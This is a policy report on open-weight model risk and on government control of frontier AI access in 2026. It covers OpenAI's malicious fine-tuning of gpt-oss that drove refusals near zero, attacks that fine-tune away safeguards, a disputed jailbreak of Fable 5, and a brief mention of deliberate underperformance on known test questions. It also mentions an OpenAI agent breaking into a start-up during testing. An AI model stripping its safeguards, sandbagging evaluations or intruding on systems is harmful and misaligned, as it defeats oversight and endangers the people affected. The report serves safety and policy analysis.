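Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker was skilled in machine learning and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

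OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it got no worse at general science questions. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

The researchers compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

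The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology.

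Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved almost nothing. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either subject. OpenAI then released it in August 2025.

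The researchers did not give the three rival open models the same harmful training, so those models could have been more dangerous than their scores indicated. The comparison therefore overstates the risk that gpt-oss added and understates the total risk from open models. The researchers also had limited training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable of harm than they did.

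### Does the result still hold?

The conclusion was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it doesn't apply to the best open models of 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and K2.6 overlap, so K2.6 may not be better, but Moonshot has since released K3 and K3.1 Pro, which are stronger. OpenAI's evidence that a tuned open model stayed at or below o3's level doesn't show that models starting above that level are safe.

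The hacking result is even more out of date. The general skills that gpt-oss lacked have improved a great deal since 2025, and K3.1 Pro now performs about as well as Mythos 5 on difficult simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might eventually reach High.

The method is still useful because it covers what a model could do after someone retrains it. Moonshot published figures on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the weights, which is more than many developers do. But those figures describe the model as released, not a version trained to cause harm.

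### Weights that resist harmful training

Publishing a model's weights would be less risky if its safeguards could survive retraining. Most attempts to achieve this train a finished model to resist tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can undo these safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge from the text that a model first learns from. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats and kept the rest, which made up over 90% of the documents. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. A stricter version discarded every flagged document. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

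The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models were about as good at general tasks as the unfiltered ones, but did no better than guessing on the harder of two biology tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the earlier safeguards.

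Filtering also withstood ordinary fine-tuning. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects, but didn't restore the filtered knowledge. A business could therefore fine-tune a filtered model for its own work without accidentally removing the protection.

The results have several limits:

- The models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.
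- A filtered model can use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information.
- The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. If a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, that comes to $136. The attacker in OpenAI's test had at least a million dollars, more than 7,000 times as much.

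Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way.

Filtering is probably even harder for hacking, because a model that is good at programming already has many of the skills it needs. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) covered the most prominent attempt. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as a side effect of training on general programming data. For the public weights, the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training. According to Maier, this doubled the failure rate on Moonshot's own exploit test, but the released model still wrote working exploits for 81.0% of the flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without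 this step.

Closed providers could filter their training data too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without data on dangerous biology and let only trusted customers connect it to a database of the missing material. A jailbreak would then expose less, because the model itself would lack that knowledge.

### The case for open weights, and its cost

Open weights solve several problems that earlier sections described. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient notes to a provider or let one store them for 30 days. It can fine-tune the model without applying for approval and keep using the result as long as it likes, because no provider can shut it down. A company in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude can also use an open model.

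Open weights also help researchers, and AISI uses them in some of its own safety work. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models encourage innovation and competition, make AI more transparent, and give more people a say in how it works.

Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices help small security firms test their clients' networks more often and help criminals attack more networks.

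The main drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. When Anthropic found that Fable 5's biology classifier blocked too much, it replaced the classifier, and it could have tightened the safeguards just as easily. If someone discovers that an open model is dangerous, its developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one.

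Testing is therefore most useful before a developer publishes the weights. The British and American institutes released their first results on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, when the model was available only through Moonshot's own services. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 came out about five weeks after that. If Moonshot had offered the model only through its API for a few months, it could have seen AISI's results before deciding whether to publish the weights.

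## When do governments decide who gets access?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but they showed that a government can overrule a provider's choice of customers at short notice. The European Union instead relies on written rules that put duties on companies that make general-purpose models and, in rare cases, on companies that fine-tune them.

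### The order of June 12

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a small group of vetted partners received the less restricted Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered an engineer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own employees on temporary visas. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular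 frontier model.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An API makes this especially difficult. If a bank in Chicago had built Fable 5 into a tool for 500 employees, 30 of them on work visas, all their requests would have reached Anthropic under the bank's key, and only the bank could have told them apart. OpenAI's identity check for some API customers would not have been enough either, since it accepts a driving licence, which doesn't usually prove citizenship.

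### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

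Anthropic then tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, matched the most advanced result in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If those results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, though, and the government has not published its own. Officials also had to decide on June 12 without the later tests. They may have had other reasons for concern. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

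The AI industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so officials and Anthropic could look at the same report and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or learn it.

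By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would have shown exactly where the two sides disagreed, though it wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the government could have given different scores.

### How access came back

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The partners could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's own foreign employees regained access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

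The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government trusted vetting more than classifiers. It knew who would use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5's safeguards had to work against anyone. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, also took the decision as a sign that officials were still wary of releasing the technology broadly.

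The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's dated account rules out the June 18 return that some websites report. By July 1, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so fixing a bypass that Anthropic considered minor disrupted ordinary developers' work.

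Anthropic made four commitments to the government when it announced the return. It would:

1. give officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release;
2. tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
3. supply staff and computing power for joint research;
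4. work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this extended what Anthropic was already doing, since it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

### OpenAI's restricted preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

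OpenAI's assessment was less alarming. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the strongest version of the model found browser flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself under the test conditions. The company rated it below Critical, the top level on its risk scale, but acknowledged that benchmarks can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

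OpenAI began the preview on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI suggested names and the government responded to them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI accepted this as the quickest route to a general release, but said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It objected that the restriction kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security defenders and partners in other countries.

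Government researchers then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
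| Method | A binding export-control letter | A request |
| Main concern | A reported way past the safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Who had access in the meantime | No customers at first; from June 26, over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 companies at first |
| Length of the restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

No order required OpenAI to wait, as the official said, but the request was hard to refuse even without a threat. OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models offline, and both companies depended on officials' goodwill for later releases.

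### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

The White House official based that reply on an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, a week before Fable 5's launch. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

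Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and they can work with the government to select those partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get access first. If the government used all 30 days and the partner stage lasted 13, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would wait 43 days. An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days.

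One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a mandatory licence on Anthropic. This didn't technically breach the order, because Commerce used export law and the order leaves departments' existing legal powers unchanged. But it made the order's assurance much less useful to a company planning a launch.

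Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House has not published the final version. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, the developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

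The framework does not cover open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that a voluntary system for American developers was never likely to apply to Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The exclusion matters because some of those models are only months behind the closed models the government reviews.

Smaller companies have had to guess at the rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework includes, where the thresholds are or who counts as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished in October, and it was unclear whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Classifying the tests is easier to defend, since a developer could train a model to do deliberately badly on questions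 it had seen, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the method of choosing partners or the way to challenge a decision.

### Who does the testing

Much of the government's technical knowledge of these models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. Its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards during the dispute and GPT-5.6 before its general release. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

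CAISI measures what a model can do but doesn't decide who may use it. Under the executive order, the NSA's director makes the decision about covered models, while Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic. Hoefer objects that no published standard connects test results to consequences. A company can therefore learn what share of hacking tasks its model completed without knowing whether 30%, 60% or 90% would lead to a restriction.

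### Is an answer from an API an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Using one for a model that customers reach through an API was new.

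Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, since the order applied to people from every foreign country, including close allies.

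Either ground applies only if export law controls the model and using it through an API counts as exporting or releasing it. The weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein considers them the actual technology, so sending a copy abroad would look much like sending any other controlled file. However, the weights of Fable 5 never leave the provider's servers, so a control on the weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers.

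The law is less favourable to Commerce on API access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export office said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the technology or source code. Fable 5 customers never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to technology.

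Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access gives them some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering software. An expert can sometimes recover a program's source code, but giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States doesn't count as exporting that code. Because distillation also takes thousands or millions of answers, it is a reason to stop bulk collection but a weak reason to treat one person's question as an export.

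A better argument for Commerce is that some of the models' answers could themselves be controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If a model wrote instructions for a controlled cyber weapon, Rozenshtein thinks those instructions could arguably qualify. But Commerce's letter named the two models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. To justify banning every answer, Commerce would need some evidence that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

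No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available abroad again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could send a similar letter to another company and face the same unresolved arguments.

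### The bills in Congress

Congress was already considering a bill that would give Commerce clearer authority over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by June 30. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this authority, though Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

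The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would address whether API access is an export, but Commerce would still have to show that a model is an item covered by export law.

The bill would give providers a reason to check customers' identities, though it contains no procedure for doing so. Its definition of remote access includes access on a "negligent" basis, and a provider that never asked where its customers came from might struggle to argue that it had been careful. Companies would probably respond by collecting passports from many more people, adding to the loss of privacy that identity checks already cause.

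Two other bills deal more directly with dangerous models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent broke into a technology start-up during testing. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) described an attempt to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act.

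### When fine-tuning creates duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates the provider of a general-purpose model, which is normally the company that trained it. A provider must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later.

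A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider too. Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original model. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

The hospital from an earlier section, which wants to fine-tune a model on 20,000 clinical notes, gives an idea of the scale. A common estimate of training compute is

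6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Suppose the original model has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The hospital's notes average 1,000 tokens, and training goes through them three times, so it covers 60 million tokens.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| One-third threshold | 1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 | 4 × 10²⁴ |
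| Hospital's fine-tuning | 6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The hospital would use about 1/111,000 of the threshold. To cross it, it would need to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens, far more text than any hospital has. A company that continued training the same model on 8 trillion tokens of text, such as scientific and legal documents, would use 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations and become a provider. It would have to document its changes and the data it used. Because training the original model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the company would also take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

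Customers often can't do this calculation, because developers of closed models rarely disclose how much computing they used. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is one-third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The hospital would use about 1/900 of the lower threshold.

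The Commission expected few modifications to meet the EU's computing-power threshold at first, which spares thousands of ordinary businesses the paperwork required of model developers. But computing power is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects safety. The 2023 experiments showed that training on a few harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals, and such training would fall far below the threshold. For a closed model, the checks in the provider's fine-tuning service matter much more than this rule.

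### EU rules on access for outside evaluators

The EU also addresses who may test the strongest models. Companies can use its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, while Meta refused.

Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to test each model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. After release, they agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where one exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

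The code's legal safe harbour also commits signatories not to take legal action against these evaluators over their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 terms for testers, which required OpenAI's approval to publish.

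Companies still have a lot of discretion under these promises. They set the criteria for choosing evaluators and judge what number is "adequate", unless the Commission objects. A company could meet the code by admitting a few established groups, which would do little for a university researcher with an unusual idea.

### Should governments be the gatekeepers?

Governments have a clear advantage over companies when a model could threaten national security. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is planning an attack, or has already stolen a customer's credentials, and be unable to tell the provider. A company also loses money when it withdraws a product, which gives it a reason to see a new danger as minor. Anthropic had this incentive when it assessed the Amazon report, though its judgment may well have been correct.

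A government can also apply the same rule to every competitor. If one company delays a risky model by a month and its rivals don't, it may lose customers without preventing the danger. A common rule removes that disadvantage. The US government didn't apply one in June 2026, when it gave Anthropic a binding order and OpenAI a request. The later framework might treat closed models more equally, but outsiders can't tell while it remains secret.

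Whether an intervention is justified depends partly on what the government is trying to prevent. Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if its marginal risk is substantial and restricting any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Under the first approach, the order against Fable 5 looks hard to defend, since Anthropic found that even its small models could match the reported result. Supporters of the second can reply that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. That is a good argument about weights, which people can copy, but a weaker one about a model behind an API, which the provider can switch off at any time, as Anthropic did within hours.

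The most serious objection to how the government acted is that it was secretive. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. A company that doesn't know the standard can't design its safeguards to meet it, and customers can't plan either. A hospital that built its patient-record system on Fable 5 would have lost the model on a Friday evening, with no date for its return.

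Secret decisions also create opportunities for political pressure. The Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that an administration could give early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's, or delay a company whose rival had better connections. These examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic had reason to worry. The Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk a few months earlier, after a dispute over limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Bove notes that Anthropic was also preparing to go public, a time when a hostile government could have done it particular harm.

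The evidence doesn't establish that the order was retaliation. Amazon's report gave officials a security reason to act, they restricted OpenAI's model soon afterwards, and they lifted the controls in less than three weeks. But neither Anthropic nor the government can convincingly show whether the treatment was unfair. A process with published criteria would have made the suspicion of retaliation easier to test.

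The harm to foreigners and defenders is easier to see. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 because of their nationality, whatever they used it for, and Americans lost access too. Security teams that had received Mythos 5 to protect their software lost it until at least June 26. The order also applied to foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Customers abroad who can't count on an American API have more reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model, which the US government can't switch off.

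Delaying a closed model's release can also leave defenders less time to prepare when open models are close behind. If a government review delayed public release by 30 days while open developers kept to their schedule, the early-December gap of 93 days would fall to 63. Defenders who received the model during the review would lose no time, but those outside the approved group would have about a third less.

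Anthropic, Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress disagree on much, but all three accept that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and want Congress to set the rules. A law could let officials act within hours but require them to show a judge their evidence soon afterwards, in private if it is classified. If Congress had set a seven-day limit, Commerce would have had to defend the Anthropic order by June 19, eleven days before it lifted the controls.
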